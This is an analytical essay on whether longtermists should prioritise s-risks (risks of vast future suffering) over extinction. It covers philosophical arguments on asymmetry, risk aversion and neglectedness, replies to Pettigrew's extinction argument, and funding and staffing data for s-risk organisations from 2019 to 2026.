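Support for a shared project is weak evidence of a shared priority. Someone who funds diplomacy between great powers because she fears nuclear war would probably do so even if she had never heard of s-risks. There would be stronger evidence that she prioritizes s-risks if she also funded something that helps only against them, such as Daniel's imaginary safeguard that shuts down every superintelligent AI after a thousand years.

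The label can still affect how people carry out a shared project. Suppose a group researching conflict between AI systems can choose between two programmes with the same budget. The units in the table are percentage points of risk.

| | Reduction in extinction risk | Reduction in s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 2.0 | 1 |
| Programme B | 1.8 | 4 |

Someone who thinks only about extinction will choose A. But B is better for anyone who values a point of s-risk reduction at more than about a fifteenth of a point of extinction risk reduction, because B's three extra points of s-risk reduction then outweigh the 0.2 points of extinction risk reduction it lacks. A classical utilitarian who expects a quarter of the future to be miserable values the two kinds of point equally and should choose B. If she expects only 1% of lives to be miserable, she values a point of s-risk reduction a forty-ninth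 as much as a point of extinction risk reduction. She should then choose A, unless she wants to cooperate with people who care more about suffering, since they would gain a great deal from B and she would lose little.

Nobody will notice programme B unless somebody asks specifically about s-risks. When EAF published a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals. The agenda's main author replied that this focus definitely changed which problems to study first and made people more alert to near misses, but that he had tried to choose topics that would also be valuable to people who weren't focused on s-risks. Gloor later argued, partly because of near misses, that reducing s-risks is not simply a part of AI alignment.

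The label is therefore more useful to researchers than to the allies they hope to recruit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, now uses broader language in *Research*, an overview of its work, which describes its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from the development and deployment of advanced AI. People with many moral views can support this goal, but they may not all have the same worst case in mind. To a classical utilitarian, losing an extremely good future could be as bad as getting an equally large miserable one, and she might call either the worst case. A group that uses the broader phrase still has to decide how much effort to devote to each, so it needs a separate term for the risk of vast suffering.

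## 2020 to 2024: Reasons from duties, risk aversion and neglectedness

Shared projects let longtermists reduce s-risks together without agreeing about ethics, but they gave someone with symmetric values no reason of her own to prioritize s-risks over extinction. Philosophers and s-risk researchers have since offered several. Some are based on our duties to the people we bring into existence, some on caution when the stakes are high, and some on how much an extra researcher could achieve. She can accept these reasons without being a negative utilitarian or doubting her moral view, though a few depend on stronger claims about suffering than they seem to.

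### The Asymmetry and its victims

According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) explains its appeal in terms of complaints. Someone we create who has a bad life can complain about what we did, but if we don't create someone whose life would have been good, nobody exists to complain. Johann Frick compares creating people to making promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them.

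This idea favours extinction if applied crudely. Thomas imagines Adam, who stands for the present generation and has a life worth 10. Adam can stay alone, or he can create Eve and Cain, who would have good lives, and Abel, whose life would be worth −1. Abel would have a complaint, but nobody would have one if Adam stayed alone. Any long future will contain some Abels, so it seems that we should prevent such a future. Thomas doesn't find this compelling, because he distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require Adam to create them, but they may make creating all three permissible despite Abel's bad life.

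Thomas builds this into a theory for comparing two futures. Gains to people who exist in both futures count in full. So do gains from having different people with better lives, as long as the number of people stays the same. Extra people count only if their lives would be bad overall. When the future is uncertain, the theory uses expected numbers and expected welfare.

In the earlier example, the future contains 10²⁴ lives, of which 99% are happy (worth 1 each) and 1% are miserable (worth −1 each). The extra people are well off overall, so on this theory their existence counts neither for nor against survival. Preventing extinction therefore matters only for the eight billion people alive now, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth at most 80 million happy lives. Making the miserable 1% happy is worth 2 × 10²² happy lives, so cutting that s-risk by one percentage point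 is worth 2 × 10²⁰, at least 2.5 trillion times as much. A classical utilitarian would instead value the cut in extinction risk 49 times as much as the cut in s-risk.

But making every happy life about 2% better would count as much as rescuing the miserable 1%. This version of the Asymmetry is a reason to improve the future rather than prolong it, and it gives suffering no special weight when the number of people is fixed. In that sense it is independent of suffering-focused ethics, although Gloor's 2016 list of suffering-focused intuitions included a similar one, that making people happy matters more than making happy people.

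Other versions favour preventing misery. Almost any large policy changes who will be born. Suppose that, by making Adam slightly worse off, we could replace future people whose lives are slightly good with different people whose lives are much better. On what Thomas calls a narrow view, we shouldn't, because Adam would have a complaint and the people with slightly good lives would not. But if their lives are slightly bad, they have complaints too, which could easily outweigh Adam's. Someone with a narrow view can therefore accept sacrifices to prevent miserable lives, even if she would refuse to make the same sacrifices for a better utopia. Thomas concludes that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

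A classical utilitarian has to reject all of these versions, and has some good arguments for doing so. Thomas acknowledges that under the Asymmetry we may have to choose A over B and B over C but not A over C, which makes the Asymmetry hard to combine with ordinary decision theory. Beckstead (2013) considered such views one of the strongest objections to his case for shaping the far future, and spent a chapter of his dissertation arguing against them.

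### When extra happy lives matter less

DiGiovanni also appeals to the view that each extra happy life adds less value than the last, while each extra miserable life is just as bad. Someone can hold this view without seeming especially concerned about suffering. Suppose that doubling the number of happy people raises the value of their lives by 89% rather than 100%. In a world of eight billion people, 1% of them miserable, happiness still outweighs misery by about 15 to 1. In a future of 10²⁴ people with the same proportions, happiness and misery cancel out, and a larger future would be worse than none.

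A view that looks nearly symmetric on Earth can therefore have the same implications for the far future as one that gives each miserable life 99 times the weight of a happy one. It is a milder form of suffering-focused ethics, but its emphasis on suffering increases as the population grows.

Beckstead argued against this view in another chapter. One awkward consequence is that the value of a person's happy life depends on how many happy people live elsewhere, even in galaxies that will never have contact with that person's. Defenders also have to explain why the same doesn't apply to misery. They can say that a person in agony needs help just as urgently when others are in agony too, but this is already a claim about the special urgency of suffering.

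### Minimal morality

In 2022 Gloor proposed a way to think about future people without deciding what whole populations are worth. He divided morality into two parts, ambitious and minimal. Ambitious morality is for people who want to do as much good as possible, and he thought it has no uniquely correct answer about creating new beings. One altruist may want to create happy lives and another to prevent unhappy ones. Minimal morality is what everybody owes to others whatever their goals, and Gloor summed it up as "don't be a jerk".

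To apply this to beings who don't exist yet, he imagined a court hearing in which possible people address their creators. They can make appeals, such as for the best possible chance of a happy existence, but only an altruist needs to listen to those. They can also make complaints, which nobody who cares about fairness can justify ignoring. Someone could complain that her creators gave her a life she regrets, or put her in poor circumstances when they could easily have provided better ones. A mind condemned to constant misery could complain even if its creators had also made it want to exist.

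Gloor compared this to having children. Parents are free to want as many as they like, but they must take reasonable precautions so that none of them ends up predictably unhappy. People who want to fill the galaxy with happy beings have a similar responsibility not to fill it with miserable ones by accident.

This argument does not depend on suffering-focused ethics. A classical utilitarian can accept the responsibility and still aim for the largest happy population. The argument also avoids the world-destruction objection, because minimal morality protects people who already exist. Gloor said that minimal morality forbids destroying an existing paradise to prevent a pinprick.

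However, the argument requires much less than making s-risks a priority. A builder has to install fire escapes but doesn't have to devote his life to fire safety. The responsibility also falls mainly on whoever creates the danger, such as a company that builds minds which might be able to suffer. It is less clear what it requires of a donor choosing whether to fund work on pandemics or s-risks, unless her donations help bring about the dangerous future. Gloor also allowed creators to defend themselves by showing they acted on a defensible view of what is best for possible people. A classical utilitarian might use this defence for the future with 1% miserable lives, but not if a small precaution would have prevented the misery. Minimal morality, whose limits Gloor called fuzzy, is therefore a strong reason to spend something on reducing s-risks, but it gives little guidance on how much.

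### Risking some people's agony for other people's joy

Knutsson (2025) has a stricter view of what creators may do. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, he imagines driving a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast. If this saves the person from chronic pain, it seems right despite the slightly greater danger to pedestrians. But driving like that only to make somebody's pleasure more intense seems unjustifiable. He calls such extra pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He argues that imposing a risk of great harm for a pure benefit is especially problematic if the people at risk haven't consented, and if somebody else would receive the benefit.

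Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives has all of these features. A hermit who swims alone risks drowning for his own enjoyment, but the victims of a space settlement that goes badly would never have had a chance of the happiness in a good future, because that future would contain different individuals. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that discourage future wars is one example of an acceptable measure.

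Knutsson says that his analysis does not merely apply suffering-focused ethics, though he also doubts that anything has positive value. He is partly right that the analysis is independent, since someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight can still object to endangering people without their consent for others' benefit. But the rule about pure benefits ranks removing bads above adding goods, a ranking that classical utilitarians reject.

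The argument may also prohibit too much. A new railway affects who meets whom, so it too will eventually lead to the birth of some people who suffer terribly and others who flourish. Knutsson can reply that any such risk must be justified, but is not absolutely prohibited. Preventing extinction also saves living people from death, so it provides more than a pure benefit. His argument is thus most useful as a constraint on how longtermists protect humanity. It gives them a reason to check each project for effects on s-risks, and a weaker reason to make reducing s-risks their cause.

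### Caution with symmetric values

Another approach keeps the same values but changes how we choose under uncertainty. The usual rule is to maximise expected value. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a cautious person give more weight to the worse possibilities.

In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) introduces risk aversion with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. But it seems perfectly rational for her to go to the first.

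Buchak's theory represents Sheila's caution with a function *r* that changes probabilities into weights. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome, plus each step up to a better outcome multiplied by *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², which is fairly strong caution, a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the second reserve is worth 25 species to her.

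Suppose the future has a 20% chance of being worth −100, a 30% chance of being worth 0 and a 50% chance of being worth +100. Its expected value is 30. The chance of getting at least 0 is 80%, so its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.8² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 = −100 + 64 + 25 = −11

The next table shows what happens if a project moves five percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

| Five points move | Gain in expected value | Gain in risk-weighted value |
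|---|---|---|
| from −100 to 0 | 5 | 8.25 |
| from 0 to +100 | 5 | 5.25 |
| from −100 to +100 | 10 | 13.5 |

Avoiding the worst future is now about 1.6 times as important as securing the best one, although the two are equally far from zero in value. A classical utilitarian can accept this reason to reduce s-risks without changing her view of suffering.

The strength of the reason depends on the forecast. For small changes, the ratio equals the chance of avoiding the worst future divided by the chance of getting the best one. In the table below, the remaining probability is assigned to a future worth 0.

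| Chance of −100 | Chance of +100 | Importance of avoiding the worst relative to securing the best | Risk-weighted value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 79 |
| 20% | 50% | 1.6 | −11 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.9 | −1 |

Someone who thinks a wonderful future is very unlikely has a strong extra reason to work on s-risks, while someone who thinks it is nearly certain has almost none. In the first case, the effect on the choice to work on s-risks is the same as that of an N-ratio of 10.

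Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad futures, though, not to suffering as such. A future in which 99% of lives are happy is one of the better outcomes overall, so risk aversion adds nothing to the case for rescuing the other 1%. It strengthens the case only for reducing s-risks in the narrower sense of futures worse than extinction. If someone's list of outcomes contains nothing worse than extinction, risk aversion favours preventing extinction. Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that her theory requires us to spend money on averting extinction rather than on improving people's health today, but to put their health ahead of improving the chances of a wonderful future.

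### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

If extinction has a value of 0, a cautious person should prefer certain extinction to a future with the risk-weighted value of −11 shown in the table's last column. The world-destruction objection to negative utilitarianism then also applies to people who value happiness and suffering equally.

Pettigrew set out this problem in January 2022 in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* and revised the paper that August. Pettigrew (2022) measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and uses the following figures.

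| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for humanity | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years for humanity | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds expected value equal to about a billion happy years. But suppose the donor is moderately cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, so that a 50% chance of seeing 100 species is worth as much to her as seeing about 35 for certain. Pettigrew shows that she should instead give to the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

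Her caution reduces the weight on the happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million and raises the weight on the miserable future from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future then gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one. In this model, the ranking reverses when the power is above about 1.4.

Pettigrew found that changing the probability of extinction did not affect the result, but other changes did. A donor with a power of 1.5 would prefer survival again if art, science and other achievements made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At a power of 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable would not be enough. Spending part of the money on improving the future also favoured survival, unless the donor was more cautious.

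He then argued that even people who are not cautious themselves should choose this way. If eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous mountain and three would rather turn back, Pettigrew thinks their leader should descend, because when our choices might harm others we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Future populations will probably include many cautious people. As Mogensen explains, Buchak also argued that we should be highly risk-averse by default when we act for others, especially for future individuals.

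Pettigrew did not present this as a reason to end the world. In January he wrote that he had found no clear flaw in the argument but hoped there was one. In the August version he expected many readers to conclude that something was wrong with the longtermist's values or with consequentialism, but he remained agnostic himself.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent more naturally explains the intuition that the leader should descend, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why it seems fine to give somebody a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if that person might be cautious.

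Future people create a further difficulty because our choices affect their attitudes to risk. In one example, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties who will grow up cautious, or a different child in your stable thirties who will grow up to love risk. The first child's life could go very well or very badly, while the second child's will certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child would have wanted you to wait, and the risk-loving child would have wanted you to take the gamble, so either choice turns out to be wrong.

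Their most important reply is that ending humanity is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. In Pettigrew's model, the donation to the Quiet End Foundation reduces the 1 in 10 million risk of misery by only about one part in 100,000. A project that reduced the risk of misery by the same fraction, by making permanent totalitarianism less likely, would also preserve humanity's chance of a happy future, so it is better whatever one's attitude to risk. Real attempts to cause extinction would probably involve war, a ruined climate or dangerous AI, all of which could make a miserable future more likely.

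This turns Pettigrew's argument into one for reducing s-risks. It doesn't fully remove the problem, since Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that early extinction might still be better than late extinction if those were the only options. But work on s-risks can change that too. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of the worst future from 20% to 10%, and raising the chance of the future worth 0 by the same amount, raises the risk-weighted value from −11 to 6, which gives a cautious person a reason to want humanity to survive.

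Caution about risk can also conflict with preventing suffering. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets whose civilisations will either both become dystopias, with a 30% chance, or both become utopias. Humanity can end itself now, or it can first wait to find out whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there, which has a 50% chance of being possible. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia to 15% but also lowers the chance of a utopia. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², waiting scores −15.5 and ending humanity now scores −2, so someone who mainly wants to avoid risk would not wait, even though someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would.

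The decision theory itself is also open to doubt. Suppose Sheila makes a similar choice for a second day, when the risky reserve has 100 new species only if the first day's risky reserve had none. Playing safe both times gives her 98 species, but taking both gambles guarantees 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan for them together and will take both gambles. He thinks that if she doesn't know, the result is no worse than some that expected value theory allows when people's beliefs change.

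A risk-averse classical utilitarian has a reason to prioritise preventing the very worst futures, possibly as much as preventing extinction. But she has to be risk-averse on humanity's behalf, think that the best futures are unlikely, and accept a theory that may rank extinction above survival if she can't make the worst futures less likely.

### Neglected, and perhaps easier

One can accept the practical arguments without changing one's values or decision theory. DiGiovanni notes that work aimed at reducing s-risks receives far fewer resources than work aimed at preventing extinction, so its best opportunities are more likely to be untaken. But others may already be doing some of the same work for different reasons. For example, reducing political polarisation might reduce s-risks, and many people work on polarisation because they want better government.

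Suppose $10 million a year is spent on s-risks, and $500 million on polarisation and conflict, which reduces s-risks a tenth as much per dollar. Total spending is then equivalent to $60 million of direct work on s-risks. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to this total, it is a sixth of what the $10 million figure alone would suggest. This weakens the case for some of the common-ground projects that Baumann recommended, because a project with many natural supporters is unlikely to be very neglected. The neglectedness argument is stronger for research that few others have a reason to do. DiGiovanni's main example is technical work to prevent destructive conflict between AI systems, which receives less attention than AI alignment.

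DiGiovanni also takes up Althaus and Gloor's claim that avoiding the worst may be easier than achieving a utopia, because a utopia has to satisfy many conditions at once. But an unlikely outcome isn't necessarily hard to influence. In two earlier examples, a utopia needed five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, and vast suffering could arise in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance. Halving the chance that one of the conditions fails makes the utopia about four percentage points more likely, while halving the chance of one of the ten ways reduces the total risk of vast suffering by only 0.8 points.

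The claim is more convincing if vast suffering itself requires several things to go wrong. Suppose it requires three independent failures, each with a 20% chance. Preventing any one of them would prevent the suffering, but the chance of all three happening is only 0.8%, so a project can reduce the risk by at most 0.8 percentage points. Suffering that is easier to prevent in this way was usually less likely to begin with. DiGiovanni concedes a related point, that the low probability of the worst s-risks limits the value of reducing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good.

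AI may be an exception. Making sure that advanced AI does what people intend is very difficult, but solving parts of that problem may be enough to prevent s-risks. DiGiovanni describes a bug at OpenAI that made a language model maximize the text that people had rated poorly instead of minimizing it. A similar error could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system whose goals included preventing suffering. A safeguard against such reversals might be far easier to design than a fully aligned AI. But DiGiovanni adds that such a problem is a priority only if others wouldn't solve it anyway, and a company has a strong incentive to fix a bug that makes its product useless.

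### Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers

In 2023 Gloor made a practical argument about who should work on s-risks. He wrote that people had started working on them because they thought vast suffering would be overwhelmingly bad, not because they had found something they were good at preventing. The most promising ways to reduce s-risks from AI now seemed to require knowing how AI systems work and how companies train them, knowledge that alignment researchers had and most of the s-risk community lacked.

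Gloor suggested that researchers could design an AI's goals so that a small error cannot produce the worst possible outcome, or prevent training from creating spiteful systems. They could also try to make the first very powerful AI systems more similar to each other and better at coordinating. Researchers who expected alignment to fail could still influence how it failed. Gloor thought it unclear whether alignment work in general increases or reduces s-risks, but he expected that combining it with targeted safeguards could reduce them overall.

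Comparative advantage depends on what someone gives up to do a task, not just on how good they are at it. Suppose an alignment researcher can produce ten units of alignment work or five units of s-risk work in a year, and a philosopher can produce one unit of either. The researcher is five times as good at s-risk work but gives up two units of alignment work for each unit of it, while the philosopher gives up only one, so the philosopher should work on s-risks. If the philosopher could produce only a fifth of a unit of s-risk work, the researcher should do it instead, and this may well be the case for highly technical questions. Gloor listed opportunity cost among the things researchers should consider. Much of what he asked for also took little effort: keeping s-risks in mind while thinking about AI strategy, and noticing when a good opportunity appeared.

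Gloor thought longtermists underrated three arguments for caring about s-risks. One combined his account of minimal morality with the idea that someone who focuses on existing people can reasonably want to prevent both extinction and s-risks. This argument gives people with many different values a reason to take precautions.

Another was that people have two types of motivation. When they reject suffering-focused views as bleak, they are usually thinking of their considered goals, such as close relationships or great achievements. Gloor shared such goals and thought they mattered for people who already have them. But people also act on impulse, and he believed that they do so more to escape discomfort than to seek pleasure. Since beings who don't exist yet have no considered goals, he used impulsive motivation to judge what would be good for them. This view explains how someone can love life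 and still see nothing wrong with an empty planet, but it is suffering-focused and won't persuade anyone who thinks pleasure is worth creating for its own sake.

Gloor's remaining argument was that a dystopia can contain more bad than a utopia can contain good. Many people want freedom, variety and contact with reality, while a dystopia can be monotonous, isolated and unfree. Wei Dai had replied to a similar point in 2017 that good things may be complicated without needing many more resources. The disagreement is partly about facts. If a life that a pluralist considers excellent takes ten times as much energy as an equally intense miserable one, a galaxy could hold ten times as many miserable lives as excellent ones. Even with symmetric values, the worst future would then be ten times as bad as the best one is good. If the extra energy is negligible, this source of asymmetry disappears.

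Gloor accepted that people can defensibly hold moral views that do not make s-risks a main priority. He asked longtermists as a group to give s-risks significant attention, in proportion to their members' values, and asked individual researchers to consider whether they were unusually well placed to help.

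## 2019 to 2026: What longtermist funders, advisers and researchers did

By 2023, when Gloor asked longtermists to give s-risks significant attention, people had been trying to interest them in the subject for ten years. These efforts had some visible results, which vary in how strongly they show that longtermists care about s-risks. An author gives up nothing by mentioning s-risks in a paragraph, while an adviser who ranks them highly directs people to s-risk work who might otherwise have worked on pandemics, and a funder gives up other uses of the money. Motives matter too, because someone can fund research on conflict between AI systems without caring about s-risks at all.

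### A workshop and six grants

EAF ran three research workshops on s-risks in 2019. In May, 21 researchers in AI safety and AI strategy spent two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area discussing how to prevent very bad outcomes from AI. They came from organizations including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. On average, they rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and the logistics 4.5, and they considered the event about four times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise.

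Taken literally, the last figure means the roughly 52 researcher-days at the workshop were worth about 210 days of the participants' usual activities, a little less than one person's working year. The participants had also chosen to come, and researchers who expected little from the subject probably did not attend. EAF's report that several people became more involved in relevant research after its workshops is more meaningful, though EAF did not say how many or what they stopped doing instead.

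EAF's grantmaking fund held its first application round that year and made six grants totaling $221,306, an average of about $37,000 each. Another $600,000 stayed in the fund, partly because EAF had failed to hire someone to investigate applications. EAF advised donors interested in the fund to support EAF instead. It also had a $1,000,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, so at that point it was shorter of people than of money.

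### Where the money went

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), then under another name, spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. For 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) planned to spend $994,000 and employ the equivalent of 7.4 full-time staff, some of them on projects other than s-risks. Growth continued until late 2022, when a sudden shortfall led CLR to cut its 2023 budget by 30% and its staff to take voluntary pay cuts. CLR had enough money for six months and was seeking at least $750,000 to cover another three, which implies that it was still spending about $3 million a year.

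The Center on Long-Term Risk has requested smaller amounts since then. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget and hire several people. The fund that EAF started has made 46 grants. The latest two on the center's list, from early 2026, were $5,000 to model the conditions for certain harmful scenarios and £1,200 for research on how AI agents might influence each other's choices without contact.

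The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which promotes suffering-focused ethics more openly, is much smaller still. It put its usual budget at around $125,000 a year. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked for $200,000, enough for about three full-time staff, and reported that all of CRS's money came from individual donors. Large funders have therefore supported the group that does technical research on AI, but not the one that openly argues for the underlying values. They may not have rejected CRS, since it was only starting to explore applying for outside funding.

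Much more money goes to subjects that s-risk researchers care about but that go by other names. In 2021 a Swiss nonprofit committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that works on cooperation between AI systems. The nonprofit, then called Polaris Ventures, had assets of around $200 million in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. Now called Macroscopic Ventures, it made about $30 million in grants in 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. It has funded the Center on Long-Term Risk in the past. In Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile, the nonprofit gives a ceiling of $100 million a year, but this covers investments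 as well as grants, and animal welfare as well as AI.

S-risk researchers expect conflict, malevolence and the suffering of artificial minds to be three of the main ways vast suffering could arise, so someone could count Macroscopic's $30 million as money for reducing s-risks. Someone could also count almost none of it, because people with no interest in s-risks could endorse the same work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, describes its mission as supporting research on the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all".

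| Year | Money | Amount | Specifically for s-risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EAF's six grants | $221,306 | Yes |
| 2021 | Commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million | No |
| 2023 | Center on Long-Term Risk's spending after the cut | about $3 million | Mostly |
| 2025 | All Macroscopic grants | about $30 million | A part at most |
| 2026 | Center on Long-Term Risk's request | $400,000 | Mostly |
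| 2026 | Center for Reducing Suffering's request | $200,000 | Partly |

The strength of the argument from neglectedness depends on which spending one counts, as in the earlier example of polarisation. If specialist groups spend $3 million a year and Macroscopic's $30 million reduces s-risks half as much per dollar, the total is equivalent to $18 million of specialist work, so s-risks are much less neglected than the $3 million alone would suggest.

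Even the larger count is small beside spending on other catastrophic risks. A single grant in June 2025 gave $25,649,888 to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*. That is 64 times what the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for a few months later. 80,000 Hours estimates that efforts to prevent engineered pandemics receive $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

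80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and elsewhere estimates that around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control. The ratio is at least 20 to 1, although the first estimate may be several years older than the second.

A ratio of 20 to 1 doesn't show that too few people work on s-risks. Suppose each doubling of the number of people working on a problem does the same amount of good, so that going from 50 to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The best division of people between two problems is then proportional to the good that one doubling does in each. If doubling the alignment workforce would do 20 times as much good as doubling the s-risk workforce, the present division is about right. If the two doublings would do equal good, each field should have about 525 people. So someone with a high N-ratio can think s-risks are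 neglected while a classical utilitarian who is optimistic about the future thinks the same division is sensible.

### From mention to ranking

References to s-risks have become fairly common among longtermists. For example, *Preventing S-risks*, which Effective Thesis offers to students looking for a research topic, presents these risks as speculative but supported by historical precedents. Two of the best-known longtermist books, both by people who had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, acknowledge that the future could be terrible.

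Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, with one in ten from unaligned AI, but gives no separate estimate for futures full of suffering. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill spends a chapter on whether the future will be good. He allows that the worst futures may be worse than the best ones are good, but he thinks they are much less likely because people often pursue good things for their own sake and rarely pursue bad things that way. Neither Ord nor MacAskill makes s-risks a leading priority.

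In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours archive had 11 items tagged "S-risks", compared with 18 on the moral status of digital minds, 29 on power-seeking AI and 46 on engineered pandemics. Five of the 11 date from 2025 or 2026, so the subject is coming up more often. But nine of the 11 are podcast episodes with titles about other things, such as feeding the world through a nuclear winter or the effect of AI on democracy. The only item with s-risks in its title is a short profile from September 2022.

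That profile does show that s-risk researchers had some influence. It uses the Center for Reducing Suffering's division of s-risks into those that people cause deliberately, those that are side effects of something else and those that occur in nature. It also recommends work by Daniel, Baumann and Tomasik. In the same year, 80,000 Hours called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", a label that the EA Forum explains as meaning a problem that might rank among the top ones after closer study.

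After closer study, 80,000 Hours still does not rank s-risks among its top problems. It currently labels the profile "sometimes recommended". It says that working on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it gives two main reasons for the lower ranking. It knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems, and it thinks futures worse than extinction are unlikely, though it admits that this is hard to know because so little research exists.

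In June 2025, 80,000 Hours reorganised its whole list of problems and put s-risks under "emerging priorities". *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes these as more speculative at present but says they could become critical as AI develops. The group also included the moral status of digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of society to AI systems. All three were still there in November 2026. The "core problems" were loss of control over AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change.

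80,000 Hours probably ranks s-risks below factory farming, one of its core problems, because factory farming certainly exists and people already know some ways to reduce it. The ranking can't be due to indifference to suffering, since the victims of factory farming are animals in great misery.

80,000 Hours also lists the beliefs on which its rankings depend. Someone who cared about neither future generations nor animals, but expected transformative AI by 2030, would plausibly still put AI risks and biological risks at the top, because they threaten people alive today. This reason doesn't extend to s-risks, because most of the victims would live in the distant future and many would not be human. The case for working on s-risks therefore weakens if a donor doubts longtermism or the importance of nonhuman minds. A funder who wants its money to do good under several worldviews has a reason to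 prioritize risks that threaten people alive today, whatever it thinks about happiness and suffering.

### Longtermists who were not persuaded

Much of this resistance, like Christiano's 2017 estimates, is about probability and practical opportunities rather than ethics. But some people disagree about how bad the suffering would be. In one online discussion, a reader said s-risks seemed only a bit worse than death to him, and perhaps twice as bad as human extinction. Another participant asked if he would give up three hours of life to avoid an hour of the worst pain he had ever felt. He said he would probably keep the three hours, although he wouldn't accept an hour of such pain for one extra hour of life.

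For him, an hour of the worst pain he has known is therefore between one and three times as bad as an hour of his life is good. If a terrible future is twice as bad as a good future is good, s-risks that were half as likely as extinction and equally easy to reduce would be just as important as extinction risks. If they were 100 times less likely than extinction, they would be a fiftieth as important. But his answer concerns pain he has survived, and the worst futures could contain far worse suffering.

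The Center on Long-Term Risk's fundraising appeal of late 2022 included more favourable judgements. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was glad that somebody was trying to prevent fates worse than the destruction of civilisation, but he thought the group had made only a little progress and had spent effort on obvious dead ends. His support fits the claim that s-risks deserve some resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, went further, calling s-risk reduction and AI cooperation high priorities almost regardless of a person's values. He had previously worked at the group but left to do AI forecasting at a company, where he thought he could do it better. The group chose both statements to attract donors, so they aren't evidence of how common such opinions were.

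The appeal also gave donors reasons to give that had little to do with s-risks. The group had studied when advanced AI might arrive and how likely humanity is to meet aliens, and its summer fellows had gone on to work for other longtermist organisations. A donation was therefore only weak evidence that the donor considered s-risks a priority.

Job changes are more informative. Mia Taylor was the Center on Long-Term Risk's interim research director for six months in 2025, then left for Forethought. According to the center's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), she decided after much reflection that she expected to do more good by working on other longtermist priorities, though she hoped to keep contributing to s-risk reduction. She knew the arguments and the available projects better than almost anyone. But one person's choice also depends on her skills and circumstances, so it shouldn't be taken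 as a judgment on the whole field.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's own list of research includes a paper that raises a more radical doubt, *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton (the group's executive director until January 2025) and two colleagues. It starts from the difficulty of predicting how our actions will affect the far future, and develops ways to set aside the effects we are clueless about. One way is to ignore the individuals for whom we can't tell which option would be better, and decide based on everyone else.

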